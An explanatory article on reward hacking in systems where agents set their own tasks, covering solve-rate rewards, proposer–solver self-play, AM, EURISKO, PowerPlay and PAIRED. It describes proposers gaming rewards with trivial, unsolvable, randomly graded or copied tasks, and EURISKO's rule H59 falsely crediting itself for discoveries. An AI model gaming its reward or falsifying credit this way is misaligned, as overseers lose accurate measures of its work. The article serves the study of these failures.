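# Reward hacking when agents are rewarded for completing subgoals they set themselves

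## How an agent comes to be rewarded for goals it sets itself

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent tries something, a scoring rule returns a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent to make highly rewarded behavior more likely. The agent's policy is its current way of choosing what to do. A robot arm's policy turns camera images into motor commands. For a language model, the policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to every possible answer to a question.

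People normally supply an agent's tasks. In some systems the agent also supplies its own, by picking goals, writing practice problems, or dividing a large goal into parts, and its reward depends on how those tasks turn out. It can then raise its score by getting better at the tasks or by switching to tasks that earn higher scores, even if it learns nothing from them.

Reward hacking means earning high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. For example, a coding agent might rewrite the tests instead of fixing the program. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe it as a gap between the true objective, which the developers care about but cannot measure directly, and the proxy, which is the score used in training. Hacking occurs when training shifts the agent towards behaviour that raises the proxy and lowers the true objective. A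 training algorithm that searches hard for reward is enough to cause this, even if the agent has no bad intent.

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Wang and colleagues explain that early in training, a high proxy score usually accompanies good work. Stronger optimisation then pushes the agent into unusual behaviour that the scoring rule wasn't designed for, and the score stops tracking the quality of the work. The problem is greater when agents set their own tasks, because an agent can raise its success rate by choosing easier ones. The rate is then much weaker evidence of skill than it would be if somebody else had chosen the tasks.

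### Why anyone lets an agent set tasks

Agents come to be rewarded for goals they set themselves partly because of how training turns scores into rewards. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm for training language models to reason, has the model attempt each problem several times, often eight. It subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes attempts with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely. For example, if two of eight attempts are right and score 1 while the rest score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets +1.7 and each wrong one gets −0.6.

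If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. *POPE* (2026), a paper on training with hard problems, points out that larger batches and longer runs do not help, because the update on such a problem is exactly zero. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) analyses how GRPO likewise stalls on problems that the model already solves. A fixed set of problems therefore becomes less useful for training as the model improves, and the model may never learn from the hardest ones.

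*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the effort of building large, high-quality collections of human-written problems may soon become unsustainable. It adds that such problems might have little left to teach a system that surpasses human ability. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) also starts from a shortage of human-made training data. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a fixed collection cannot expose a weakness in an area that its compilers left out.

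The hoped-for remedy is an automatic curriculum, a sequence of training tasks that an algorithm adapts to the learner's ability. One way to create such a curriculum is self-play, in which a system learns from tasks or opponents it supplies itself. For example, the program AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. Its opponent improved as fast as it did, so the games never became too easy.

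### Three arrangements

*Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues, 2021) defines autotelic agents as those that can set their own goals and learn to achieve them from their own learning signals. Such an agent observes its situation, draws a goal from a set of possible goals, tries to reach it, computes its own reward for the attempt and updates its policy. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a general version in which the agent also revises its reward function and its rule for choosing goals. These agents are modelled on children at play. Sigaud and colleagues describe children as having a changing interest in possible goals and avoiding spending too long on those that are too easy or too hard. An agent rewarded only for reaching its goals has no such reason to move on from the easy ones, so its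 designer has to provide one.

Other systems divide the work between two roles. A proposer sets a task, a solver attempts it, usually several times, and a checking procedure marks the attempts. The solver's reward depends on its marks, and the proposer's on how the solver did. Often one language model fills both roles under two sets of instructions, so both kinds of reward update the same model. People also call this self-play, but it differs from AlphaZero's self-play at Go, where the rules settle who has won and one side's gain is the other's loss. Here the proposer helps define the contest, and both roles can end up with no reward. From this difference, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* that exhaustive self-play at Go leads to strong play, whereas a sufficiently clever proposer can maximise its own reward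 with strategies that teach the solver nothing useful.

An agent may also receive its main goal from outside and choose only its subgoals, the steps towards that goal. For example, a program that has to prove a difficult theorem can break it into smaller statements and earn reward for proving each one, even if every attempt at the whole proof fails. Human tutors also break hard tasks into manageable parts. The risk is that the agent collects reward for proving easy, true statements that don't help prove the theorem. Whether the theorem gets proved is still an outside test, which an agent that invents all its goals lacks unless someone adds one.

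### What the solve rate pays for

Most proposer rewards are calculated from the solve rate *s*, the share of the solver's attempts at a task that succeed. For example, the proposer might ask for the remainder when 3 to the power of 20 is divided by 7, which is 2. If the solver gives that answer in two of eight attempts, then *s* = 2/8 = 0.25.

If the proposer's reward is the solver's success rate, *s*, a question with *s* = 0.25 earns 0.25 and asking for 2 + 2 earns 1, so the proposer learns to ask trivial questions. If the reward is instead 1 − *s*, to encourage difficulty, the first question earns 0.75 and an impossible one earns 1. Yang and colleagues describe both problems, saying that rewarding only failure leads to unsolvable noise and rewarding only success leads to trivial tasks.

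The usual compromise gives a reward of 1 − *s* when some but not all attempts succeed, and zero otherwise. Absolute Zero, a system that writes programming puzzles and checks them by running the code, uses this rule. The remainder question still gets 0.75, while 2 + 2 and the impossible question both get zero.

On paper the best result is one success in eight, which pays 7/8. But the proposer cannot order exactly one success. It can only set a task on which each attempt has some true chance *p* of succeeding, and the count then varies from one group of eight to the next. Without the exceptions, the average pay would be 1 − *p*. The exception for eight successes changes nothing, because 1 − *s* is already zero there. The exception for eight failures cancels a payment of 1, and eight failures in a row have probability (1 − *p*)^8. So

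expected pay = (1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)^8.

| True chance of success *p* | Expected pay with eight attempts |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 0.05 | 0.29 |
| 0.10 | 0.47 |
| 0.26 | 0.65 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 |

The expected reward is highest where 8(1 − *p*)^7 = 1, at *p* of about 0.26, where it is about 0.65. Very hard tasks earn little because all eight attempts usually fail, just as they would on an impossible task. Larger groups are more likely to include a success, so the peak moves towards harder tasks, to a *p* of about 0.17 with sixteen attempts and 0.06 with sixty-four. Wei and colleagues use a reward with a penalty of 0.8 when all attempts succeed or all fail. For valid tasks, this is the same reward multiplied by 1.8, with 0.8 then subtracted, so the peak does not move. They put it at around 0.2.

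Some designers prefer tasks that are neither too simple nor too hard for the current learner. Yang and colleagues use the formula *s*(1 − *s*), which is highest when half the attempts succeed. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, explain this preference in terms of information: data that is too simple contains no new structure to learn, and data that is too hard looks like noise to that learner.

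Both formulas can reward a proposer for a task that teaches the solver nothing. Wei and colleagues describe how a proposer that writes its own tests could build such a task, with a test that draws a random number and passes the submission if the number is low enough. If the test passes 26% of submissions whatever the solver writes, the proposer's expected reward is 0.65, the maximum for any task. GRPO makes the lucky attempts more likely, but their success had nothing to do with their content, so over many groups these updates cancel out.

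Worse, the rigged question, which is marked by chance, keeps an expected reward of 0.65 indefinitely, while the expected reward for a genuine problem falls from 0.65 to 0.10 as the solver learns and *p* rises from 0.26 to 0.90. No formula that uses only *s* can separate the two at the start, because their solve rates are the same. Wei and colleagues doubt that a proposer would work out such a scheme without some awareness of its own situation, which seems fair for the random-number version. But an ambiguous question can have much the same effect without any scheme, if the solver guesses between two readings and the marking accepts one of them.

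### Who checks the answer, and who checks the question

The verifier decides whether an attempt succeeded. It may run a program and compare outputs, or it may be a proof checker. It judges the answer to the task as posed. *CompassPlay* (2026), a paper on proposer rewards, makes clear that the verifier does not judge whether the task was worth posing.

A validity gate filters proposed tasks before they enter training. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, distinguish it from the reward, which acts only on admitted tasks. Their gate runs each proposed program twice and admits it only if both runs finish with the same output. This repeat run would catch most tests that draw a new random number each time. It would miss a variant that Wei and colleagues also describe, in which the test computes its "random" number from the text of the submitted code and so always gives the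 same code the same verdict.

When no program can check the answers, some systems use a majority-vote label, which treats the solver's own most frequent answer as correct. R-Zero does this when it trains on mathematics questions that it writes itself. If five of eight attempts say 12, the label is 12 and *s* is 5/8, even if the true answer is 7. Yang and colleagues warn that voting can reinforce a wrong answer that was common at the outset, because it brings in no independent evidence. Voting also disables part of the compromise rule, because at least one attempt always matches the label and *s* never reaches zero. A meaningless question that draws eight different answers would therefore earn the highest reward, 7/8.

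### Four kinds of degenerate task

A degenerate task earns its proposer reward but teaches the solver nothing useful. It can be trivial, like Liu and colleagues' example of a puzzle about a function that returns its input unchanged. Rewarding success encourages proposers to set trivial tasks like this one.

Rewarding an agent for setting itself difficult tasks encourages it to set unanswerable ones. *Questioning the Questions* (2026) sorts invalid questions mainly into those that contradict themselves, have no solution, are ambiguous or leave out necessary information.

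Rewarding the proposer for difficulty also encourages senselessly complicated tasks, even when a verifier can easily check the answers. Wei and colleagues give the example of long multiplication: the proposer lengthens the numbers until the solver fails at the rate that earns the most reward, and lengthens them again whenever the solver improves. The proposer can also chain several moderately hard problems into one. In either case, it keeps earning reward while the solver practises one narrow skill.

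The remaining kind of task is the copy, which appears when a proposer earns reward for making problems that resemble a reference problem. This reward is meant to keep practice relevant. *CompassPlay* describes a setting in which the proposer sees a theorem that the solver has already proved and earns more when its new problem has a more similar effect on training. The proposer can then earn a high reward by restating the theorem with the names changed. Because the copy is a valid problem with a checkable answer, a gate that tests only for a definite answer admits it, as it admits trivial and overcomplicated tasks.

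## Early programs that chose their own problems: AM, EURISKO and PowerPlay

*AM* (Lenat, 1976), a Stanford doctoral thesis, presented a program of the same name that explored elementary mathematics without being given a theorem to prove or a list of results to find. It was designed only to keep working on whatever it rated most interesting. The ratings came from about 250 hand-written heuristics, or rules of thumb. The same heuristics proposed the tasks and carried them out, so AM had no independent verifier.

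### AM's agenda

AM started with 115 simple concepts, such as sets, equality and union. Each concept was a record with slots for information such as its definition and examples, and most slots started empty. One slot, Worth, held a rating between 0 and 1000. A typical task was to fill in or check one slot of one concept, such as finding examples of prime numbers. AM kept its tasks on a list, the agenda, sorted by priority. It took the top task and ran the relevant heuristics, which filled in slots, created new concepts and added more tasks. A heuristic that added a task also attached a reason for it and a rating of that reason. Tasks with higher priority also got more computing time.

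The formula for priority was

priority = strength of reasons × (0.2 × value of the action + 0.3 × value of the slot + 0.5 × Worth of the concept).

AM calculated the strength by squaring the ratings of the reasons, adding the squares, taking the square root and dividing by 1000, with a ceiling of 1. In Lenat's example, the task of checking examples of primes has four reasons, rated 200, 300, 200 and 500, which gives a strength of 0.648. The action is rated 100, the slot 700 and the concept 800, so the bracket equals 630. Multiplying this by the strength gives a priority of 408.

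Repeating a reason for a task did not raise the task's priority. But AM could detect a repeat only if the wording was identical, and Lenat admits that it counted reworded reasons as new. A reworded copy of the 500-point reason would raise the priority in his example from 408 to 516 without adding any grounds for doing the task.

In its best run, AM got from sets to numbers by loosening "equal" to "the same size", then went on to multiplication and primes. It conjectured that every number has a unique factorisation into primes. Of the about 200 concepts it created, Lenat considered 130 acceptable and about two dozen significant. He called most of the others "real losers", and AM spent time on trivial ideas such as the set of even primes, which contains only the number 2.

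AM could also get stuck on degenerate tasks. It found that combining the empty set with another concept gave the empty set again. This always happens, but AM rated each new instance highly and kept collecting more instead of drawing the general conclusion. It also took "compose", an operation that chains two operations together, and applied it to itself, then did the same with the result. The final operation needed five operations as inputs and had almost no use. Lenat added a heuristic that treated very regular behaviour as a sign of trouble, which stopped most of these loops.

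He also tested how much AM depended on its own ratings, and found that it needed some reasonable ranking of tasks but that the exact numbers mattered little. When he set every initial Worth to 200, AM made much the same discoveries but took about three times as long to make each one, and many ratings drifted back to their usual values. Choosing at random among the top 20 tasks also made it three times slower. When he ranked tasks by the number of reasons alone, tasks with several poor reasons overtook tasks with one or two good ones. When AM started with equal Worths, never dropped a task and chose at random from the whole agenda, it became at least a hundred times slower.

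### The rule that claimed credit

AM made less progress as it moved away from its starting concepts, because it could not write good heuristics for the new ones. Lenat's next program, EURISKO, treated heuristics as concepts too, so that they could be used to examine, alter and rate one another. Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes one such change. A heuristic called H12 had succeeded many times, and another heuristic was to generalise anything with that kind of record. EURISKO therefore made a variant of H12 by replacing "and" with "or" in one of its conditions. The variant passed the first test of relevance more often than H12, but it was never useful any more often. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake. After tracking their performance, it kept a rule against replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions.

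A concept's worth now depended partly on its record, including how little computing time it had wasted and how many changes to it had been fruitful. EURISKO also recorded where each concept came from in a "creator" slot. According to the journalist George Johnson, these slots all held Lenat's name at first, but more and more came to hold the name of a heuristic.

One of the first heuristics that EURISKO created, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999, close to the maximum. Lenat was excited but could not see what the rule was doing so well. Close monitoring showed that whenever EURISKO made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. This raised its Worth even though it had contributed nothing to the discoveries. EURISKO generated many rules and favoured those with high ratings, so a rule that raised its own rating was likely to last.

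Lenat found this kind of trick particularly hard to prevent because the heuristics had full access to the program's code, including any safeguards he might add. He eventually set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify, but he does not report how well this worked.

Lenat himself was also a safeguard, because after each night's run he removed heuristics he thought invalid and rewarded those he understood and liked. Some of EURISKO's work also faced an outside test, in which inflating a rule's Worth could not beat a human opponent. EURISKO designed fleets for a space-battle game, Traveller, and won national tournaments in 1981 and 1982, though Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit. The fleets did exploit loopholes in the game. A hit on the crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO gave ships that needed 99 people a crew of 101.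 The first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat was content with this because his goal was to win the tournament, but he thought it had little relevance to real naval design.

H59 resembles an agent that sets itself easy goals, since both raise a score that the system keeps about itself without the improvement that the score is meant to measure. But H59 falsified its record, whereas an agent that only practises 2 + 2 really does get every answer right. Protected scoring code can prevent falsification, but it would still give full marks for 2 + 2. Requiring harder tasks would not have stopped H59 from claiming credit for them. AM's empty-set results are the closer parallel to easy goals, because they were true and AM really had found them.

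### Did AM choose well, or did it have good choices?

In a case study of Lenat's methods in AM, Ritchie and Hanna (1984) complained that much AI research consisted of building impressive programs without stating clearly what theory they contained. They found AM's techniques "somewhat obscure in spite of the impressive performance". Lenat's thesis partly supports this criticism. It lists the heuristics as separate rules, but Lenat acknowledges that the code often combined several of them, which made it hard to measure what each one contributed. He also knew that a heuristic added to produce one particular discovery would only encode that discovery. A reader who cannot inspect the rules cannot easily tell how much of the mathematics AM found and how much Lenat had put in.

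Lenat and John Seely Brown replied in *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work* (1984). They attributed much of AM's success to how it represented concepts, an explanation Lenat had already given in the EURISKO paper. AM defined each concept in a few lines of Lisp, a programming language with close ties to mathematics, and made new concepts by altering those lines. For instance, changing "set" to "list" in the definition of a set of sets gives a list of lists, which is a sensible concept. Small changes to short Lisp definitions often produce useful mathematics, so AM had many good options. Many heuristics, however, ran to over a page of code, and altering them produced rubbish until Lenat divided them into pieces of about three lines. He wrote that, seen this way, AM's success looked "much more like a fluke".

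That concedes a good deal to the critics, because it credits AM's starting language rather than its judgement. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a success in its behaviour but a methodological failure, because nobody did the follow-up studies that would have explained why it worked and why it stopped.

### Reward for learning progress

AM measured how interesting something was using hand-written rules about mathematics. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a more general measure in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991). His agent learns to predict what it will observe and is rewarded for improvement in its predictions, which is now usually called learning progress.

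A simpler plan would be to reward the agent for encountering things it predicts badly, since those are new to it. The standard objection is the noisy-television problem. An agent watching random static can never predict the next image, so it earns reward for watching indefinitely. Burda and colleagues tested a similar setup in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) by putting a television in a simulated maze and letting the agent change the channel at random. Agents rewarded for prediction error then took much longer to learn the way to the goal.

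Some invented numbers show how the two rewards differ:

| What the agent watches | Early error | Later error | Later reward for error | Reward for progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank wall | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Toy that moves in a regular way | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Television static | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

An agent can also fake progress if it measures progress carelessly. When it turns from the static to the wall, its error falls from 0.9 to 0 even though it has learned nothing. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner dealt with this in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (2007) by comparing errors only between similar situations. Their robot began with situations that were easy to learn, moved on to harder ones and avoided those where it could learn nothing.

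In *What Is Intrinsic Motivation?* (2007), Oudeyer and Kaplan applied the same idea to goals by rewarding an agent for getting better at reaching them. A goal that the agent always reaches gives no reward, and neither does an impossible one. A goal whose solve rate rises from 0.2 to 0.5 gives a reward of 0.3. SOAR, a later system for language models, measures such progress directly. The rigged test that passes 26% of submissions at random also gives no reward on average, because its true solve rate never changes.

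Eight attempts give only a rough estimate of a solve rate, so chance differences cancel out only on average. Some systems, such as CURIOUS (Colas and colleagues, 2019), use the size of the change in either direction, so that the agent returns to skills it is losing. Chance differences then no longer cancel out, and with two groups of eight attempts, the rigged test would show an average change of about 0.17. An agent rewarded this way could also gain by forgetting a skill and relearning it.

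### PowerPlay's rule for accepting a task

Schmidhuber's *PowerPlay* (2011) replaces the score with a pass-or-fail test for new tasks. The program searches for pairs, each made up of a new task and a change to its solver, starting with those that are simple to describe and quick to check. It accepts a pair only if the old solver fails the task and the changed solver can do both the new task and every earlier one.

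Suppose that the solver begins by answering 0 to every question.

1. The first task is 4 + 3. The solver answers 0 and fails. A change that stores the answer 7 for this question succeeds, so PowerPlay accepts it.
2. The second task is 5 + 6, which the solver also fails. Changing it to answer 11 to everything would solve this task but break the first one, so PowerPlay rejects that change. Storing 11 as a second answer passes.
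3. The third task is 8 + 9. The solver fails again, and a third stored answer passes.

If the solver had learned to add at the second step, it could already do 8 + 9, so PowerPlay would have rejected that task and needed a different one, such as 8 × 9.

The rule therefore excludes tasks that the solver has already mastered and tasks that no available change can solve. It also prevents the solver from gaining by forgetting a task and relearning it. But it still allows trivial novelty. A solver that memorises sums can go on to the next sum for as long as it has memory, and each one counts as new. Repeating an arbitrary string of digits also counts. The preference for simple combinations may make this worse, since storing one more answer can be a smaller change than adding a general method of addition.

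Schmidhuber's design does provide some incentive against this, because doing all the earlier tasks with less time or memory also counts as a new task. Replacing a long list of sums with a method of addition would qualify. But the design would reward making a solver more compact even if all its tasks were pointless.

### Choosing goals in a text world

Autotelic agents, which set their own goals, need a rule for choosing among the goals they can already describe. In *A Song of Ice and Fire* (2023), Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues studied such agents in ScienceWorld, a simulated world of simple science tasks where the agent reads descriptions and types commands. The goals are short phrases, and a simulated companion watches the agent and tells it which ones it has just achieved, even if it was attempting something else.

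The agents performed significantly better when they followed sequences of their own goals at which they were moderately competent, using easier goals as stepping stones to harder ones. This agrees with the case for tasks of intermediate difficulty. The agents also did better when the companion mentioned only selected achievements than when it mentioned all of them. Its selection worked rather like a validity gate, keeping the agents from practicing the many things they could do that led to nothing further.

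## One agent sets tasks for another in simulated worlds: Alice and Bob, and PAIRED

PowerPlay finds new tasks by searching through candidates. Another approach is to train a second agent to set the tasks and reward it according to how the first agent performs on them. Both agents learn at the same time, so a task that earns the second agent a high reward early in training may earn it nothing later.

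Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, called the proposer Alice and the solver Bob. The two take turns controlling the same body in a simulated world, but each has its own policy and reward. Alice sets a task by carrying it out:

1. Alice starts in some state of the world and acts. She might walk to a switch and turn off the light.
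2. She chooses a "stop" action, which hands control to Bob.
3. In the reverse version, Bob must put everything back as Alice found it. In the repeat version, the simulator resets the world and Bob must bring about the state in which Alice left it.

The verifier simply compares the state Bob reaches with the state he was supposed to reach. Bob also practises a separate target task with an external reward, such as finding a flag in a maze. Self-play is meant to help him learn that task sooner, so the task serves as an external target for self-play.

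### What Alice and Bob earn

If *t*_A is the number of steps Alice takes and *t*_B the number Bob takes, the rewards are

Bob's reward = −*t*_B

Alice's reward = *t*_B − *t*_A if this is positive, and 0 otherwise.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues multiply both by a constant to bring them into line with the external reward. They also limit the two agents' combined time. If Bob fails, *t*_B counts as all the time that Alice left him. With a limit of 30 steps, the rewards work out like this:

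| Task | Alice's steps | Bob's steps | Alice's reward | Bob's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Short, and Bob takes a detour | 5 | 12 | 7 | −12 |
| Short, and Bob fails | 5 | 25 | 20 | −25 |
| Long, and Bob fails | 12 | 18 | 6 | −18 |
| Half the time limit, and Bob fails | 15 | 15 | 0 | −15 |

Alice earns nothing from trivial tasks because Bob finishes them as quickly as she does. When Bob fails, she earns 30 − 2*t*_A. Each extra step she takes lowers her reward by two points, one for her own time and one for the time it takes away from Bob. Her best choice is therefore the shortest task that Bob cannot yet do, which is likely to be just beyond his ability.

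The repeat version also keeps out impossible tasks, since Alice has just done whatever she asks of Bob. In the reverse version, she can set tasks that Bob cannot complete. If Alice can step off a ledge in two moves and Bob cannot climb back, she earns 26 points every time and he learns nothing. Sukhbaatar and colleagues therefore use the reverse version only where actions are reversible or nearly so. They warn that even a partial imbalance could cause trouble, because Alice might concentrate on one task that takes much longer to undo than to do.

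The paper also argues that, in small worlds without chance events, Alice earns nothing once neither agent can gain by changing its policy alone. Any reward would mean that Bob was slower than her at some task and could improve by taking a faster route. Bob must also know the fastest route between any two states by then. If he were slow at a task that Alice never set, she could set it, take the fast route herself and earn a reward. This argument assumes that Alice can switch to any policy. In practice both agents learned by small adjustments, so Alice may never find the tasks at which Bob is slow.

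### The hallway and the swimming worm

The simplest experiment used a hallway of 25 positions. An agent could step left, step right or stop, and Bob's target task was to go from one random position to another and stop there. Sukhbaatar and colleagues compared four ways of training him. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the target task was slow because Bob rarely succeeded at first. An Alice who moved at random helped at the beginning, but she seldom wandered far, so Bob rarely practised long walks. An Alice who learned began with easy tasks and moved on to longer ones. With her, Bob learned about as fast as he did with the fourth method, which gave him a bonus for visiting positions he had rarely seen.

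The hallway is an easy case because the practice and target tasks are nearly the same. In a maze with a light switch, a key and a door, practice helped only if it resembled the target task, which began with the light off. When most practice rounds started with the light on, the reverse version worked well because Bob often had to turn the light back on, but the repeat version did poorly. Neither agent's reward measures this resemblance, so it depended on how the researchers had set up the light.

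In another experiment, Alice and Bob controlled a simulated swimming worm. Alice came to favor one direction, so Bob mostly learned to swim that way. Sukhbaatar and colleagues explain that Alice's reward encourages her to find the single hardest task for Bob, with no bonus for variety. They suggest training several Alices and discouraging them from behaving alike.

### When Bob overtakes Alice

*Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (Florensa, Held and colleagues, 2017) tested self-play in a simulated maze where an agent had to reach one fixed goal from many starting points. Alice walked away from the goal and Bob had to return to it. Bob learned faster than an agent trained from random starting points, but he never reached the goal from more than 40% of the starting points because Alice stopped finding useful places for him to start.

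To show how this can happen, the researchers built a simpler world with an artificial Bob who could return from anywhere within a certain distance of the goal. Within ten rounds of training, Alice had learned to stop just outside that distance, always in the same small area. When they increased Bob's range, he could get home from Alice's usual stopping place faster than she could walk there, so her reward fell to zero and she stayed where she was.

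An example with invented numbers shows why she could not recover. Suppose Alice covers one metre per step, Bob can return from up to 5 metres away, and the time limit is 30 steps. Alice walks 6 metres, Bob uses up the remaining 24 steps, and she earns 18. Bob then learns to return from 10 metres at two metres per step. He now needs 3 steps to undo Alice's 6, so she earns 0. Walking 11 metres would earn her 8, but small changes to her usual walk won't take her that far. Walking 5, 7 or 8 metres would also earn her 0, so her reward doesn't indicate whether to walk more or less far.

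Sukhbaatar and colleagues had already replied to an earlier version of this criticism, saying that it relied on a sudden jump in Bob's ability, which was unlikely in practice. The demonstration with the artificial Bob does not rebut this, because that Bob does make such a jump. The maze result is better evidence because Bob was learning normally there. But part of the trouble in the maze came from Alice's policy, which chose movements from a single bell curve and so tended to settle on one direction. Florensa and colleagues acknowledge that a policy choosing from a list of separate actions is less prone to this.

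Alice came closer to reward hacking in the earlier stage, when she earned the maximum reward by repeatedly sending Bob to the same small area, although many other places would have worked as well. Once her reward fell to zero, she was hardly hacking it.

### Selecting tasks by success rate

Florensa and colleagues' own method has no Alice. It starts from a state in which the task is already complete, such as a key in its final position in a lock, and works backwards:

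1. The robot makes short random movements from that state, and the states it passes through become new starting points.
2. The robot trains from these starting points.
3. The program keeps those from which the robot succeeds between 10% and 90% of the time.
4. The robot makes random movements from the ones that remain, which produces starting points further away. The program mixes in some old ones so that the robot does not forget them.

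A robot arm trained from random starting points placed a ring on a peg in about 10% of attempts and turned a key in a lock in about 2%, succeeding only when the ring or key started almost in place. With the reverse method, it also succeeded from a wide range of distant starting points. Without the 10–90% filter, the arm learned more slowly but still did better than with random starts.

Goal GAN, a related method, selects goals instead of starting points. Florensa, Held and colleagues presented it in *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2018). It uses a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces examples and another learns to tell them from those in a reference set. The reference set contains goals that the agent reaches sometimes but not always, so the first network learns to produce more goals like them.

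The reverse method doesn't reward any agent for proposing starting points, so no agent can learn to exploit such a reward. But the filter still relies on the solve rate, so it would keep a starting point from which the robot succeeded only by luck. The method also needs a simulator that can place the robot in any state, and a world in which random movements from the goal can eventually reach every starting point that matters.

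### A robot arm that learns from Alice's demonstrations

In *Asymmetric Self-Play for Automatic Goal Discovery in Robotic Manipulation*, Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) returned to Alice and Bob with far more computing power, training a simulated robot arm to arrange objects on a table. Alice moves the objects for a fixed number of steps, and their final arrangement becomes Bob's goal. Bob starts from the same arrangement as Alice did, so at least one solution exists. The team preferred self-play to methods like Goal GAN partly because a generative network can produce unrealistic goals.

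Alice's reward now depends on whether Bob succeeds rather than how long he takes. The older time-based reward gave very similar results when the team tried it in the same system. The team also added a rule that Alice's goal is invalid, and the episode ends, if she moves nothing or knocks an object off the table. If her goal places an object outside the area that the arm can reach and the camera can see, the goal remains valid but she loses 3 points.

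| Alice's goal | Her reward if Bob fails | Her reward if Bob succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid | 0 (Bob makes no attempt) | 0 (Bob makes no attempt) |
| Valid, but outside the area | 3 | −2 |
| Valid and inside the area | 6 | 1 |

The penalty reduces Alice's incentive to set goals outside the area but doesn't remove it. A goal inside the area that Bob fails with probability *f* earns her 1 + 5*f* on average, while a goal outside it that he always fails earns her 3. So once Bob can achieve more than 60% of the goals she finds inside the area (*f* below 0.4), she would earn more from the outside goal.

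The rules contain another loophole. Alice sets up to five goals per episode, but once Bob fails at one, he attempts no more and the program counts each remaining goal as a failure. Alice then earns 6 points for any valid goal inside the area, even if she only pushes one block slightly to the side. The loophole does not seem to have ruined the training, since in the tests with two blocks, Alice's goals generally became harder for Bob as she gained experience.

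Bob earns 1 point for each object he puts in place, loses that point if he moves the object away again, and gets 5 more for completing the arrangement. When he fails at a goal, he also learns by imitating the movements Alice used to reach it. He doesn't imitate her on goals he has achieved, because she may have reached them in a clumsy way.

The team tested Bob on pushing, turning over, lifting and stacking blocks, tasks they had designed themselves and kept out of training. He learned to do all of them. An agent trained directly on a mixture of these tasks made no progress. The best hand-made curricula, which gradually increased the distance to the goal or the share of harder tasks, never produced an agent that could lift or stack. This is strong evidence that Alice's goals were useful, because she received no reward for Bob's performance on these tests.

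The researchers then removed parts of the system one at a time. Without imitation, Bob failed completely on every test task, so rewarding Alice for setting hard goals was not enough to teach him. He also needed to see how she reached them. Letting him imitate Alice on goals he had already achieved made learning unstable when he had to turn blocks over. Removing a limit on how much each demonstration could change his policy made learning slightly slower and less steady. Setting one goal per episode instead of five slowed learning considerably.

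In a larger version with up to ten objects of varied shapes, Bob could often set a table or stand dominoes in a curve with objects he had not seen in training. He had more trouble with rolling balls, curved pieces and towers of more than three blocks.

Jansonnie, Wu and colleagues (2024) later used the same kind of self-play in *Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Robotic Manipulation through Automatic Task Generation* to teach a robot arm reusable skills with a small cube, and transferred the skills to a real robot. They also penalised Alice for goals outside a fixed workspace. They describe such penalties as a way for designers to build in their own view of which goals are worth setting.

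### PAIRED rewards the gap between two solvers

Alice can only set tasks that she can carry out in the world as it is. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) let the proposer build the world. Their system, PAIRED, trains three agents. The proposer is called the adversary, and in the maze experiments it places the solver's starting point, then the goal, and then one block at a time. The protagonist is the solver the researchers want to train. The antagonist is a second solver that attempts the same mazes and shares the adversary's reward.

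This reward is an estimate of regret, which normally means the gap between the best possible score on a task and the score that the agent actually gets. The best possible score is usually unknown, so PAIRED uses the antagonist's score in its place:

regret = antagonist's score − protagonist's score.

The adversary and the antagonist both earn this amount, and the protagonist loses it. Suppose that a solver scores up to 1 for reaching the goal, with less for a longer route:

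| Maze | Antagonist | Protagonist | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Goal behind solid walls | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One corner, which only the antagonist can get round | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Long winding path, which only the antagonist can follow | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

Under PAIRED, the adversary gets no reward for walling in the goal, because the antagonist fails as well as the protagonist. If the reward depended only on how badly the protagonist did, a maze with a walled-in goal would be as good for the adversary as any other maze the protagonist failed. The adversary gets the most reward from the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist cannot. Once the protagonist has learned to get round corners, the adversary has to build something harder.

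In the experiments, the mazes did grow more complex over time. Dennis and colleagues then tested the protagonists on mazes designed by people. PAIRED's protagonists solved a labyrinth in 40% of trials, against 10% for agents whose adversary simply minimised their score and none for agents trained on random mazes. On another difficult maze, PAIRED's protagonists succeeded in 18% of trials and the other two groups in none.

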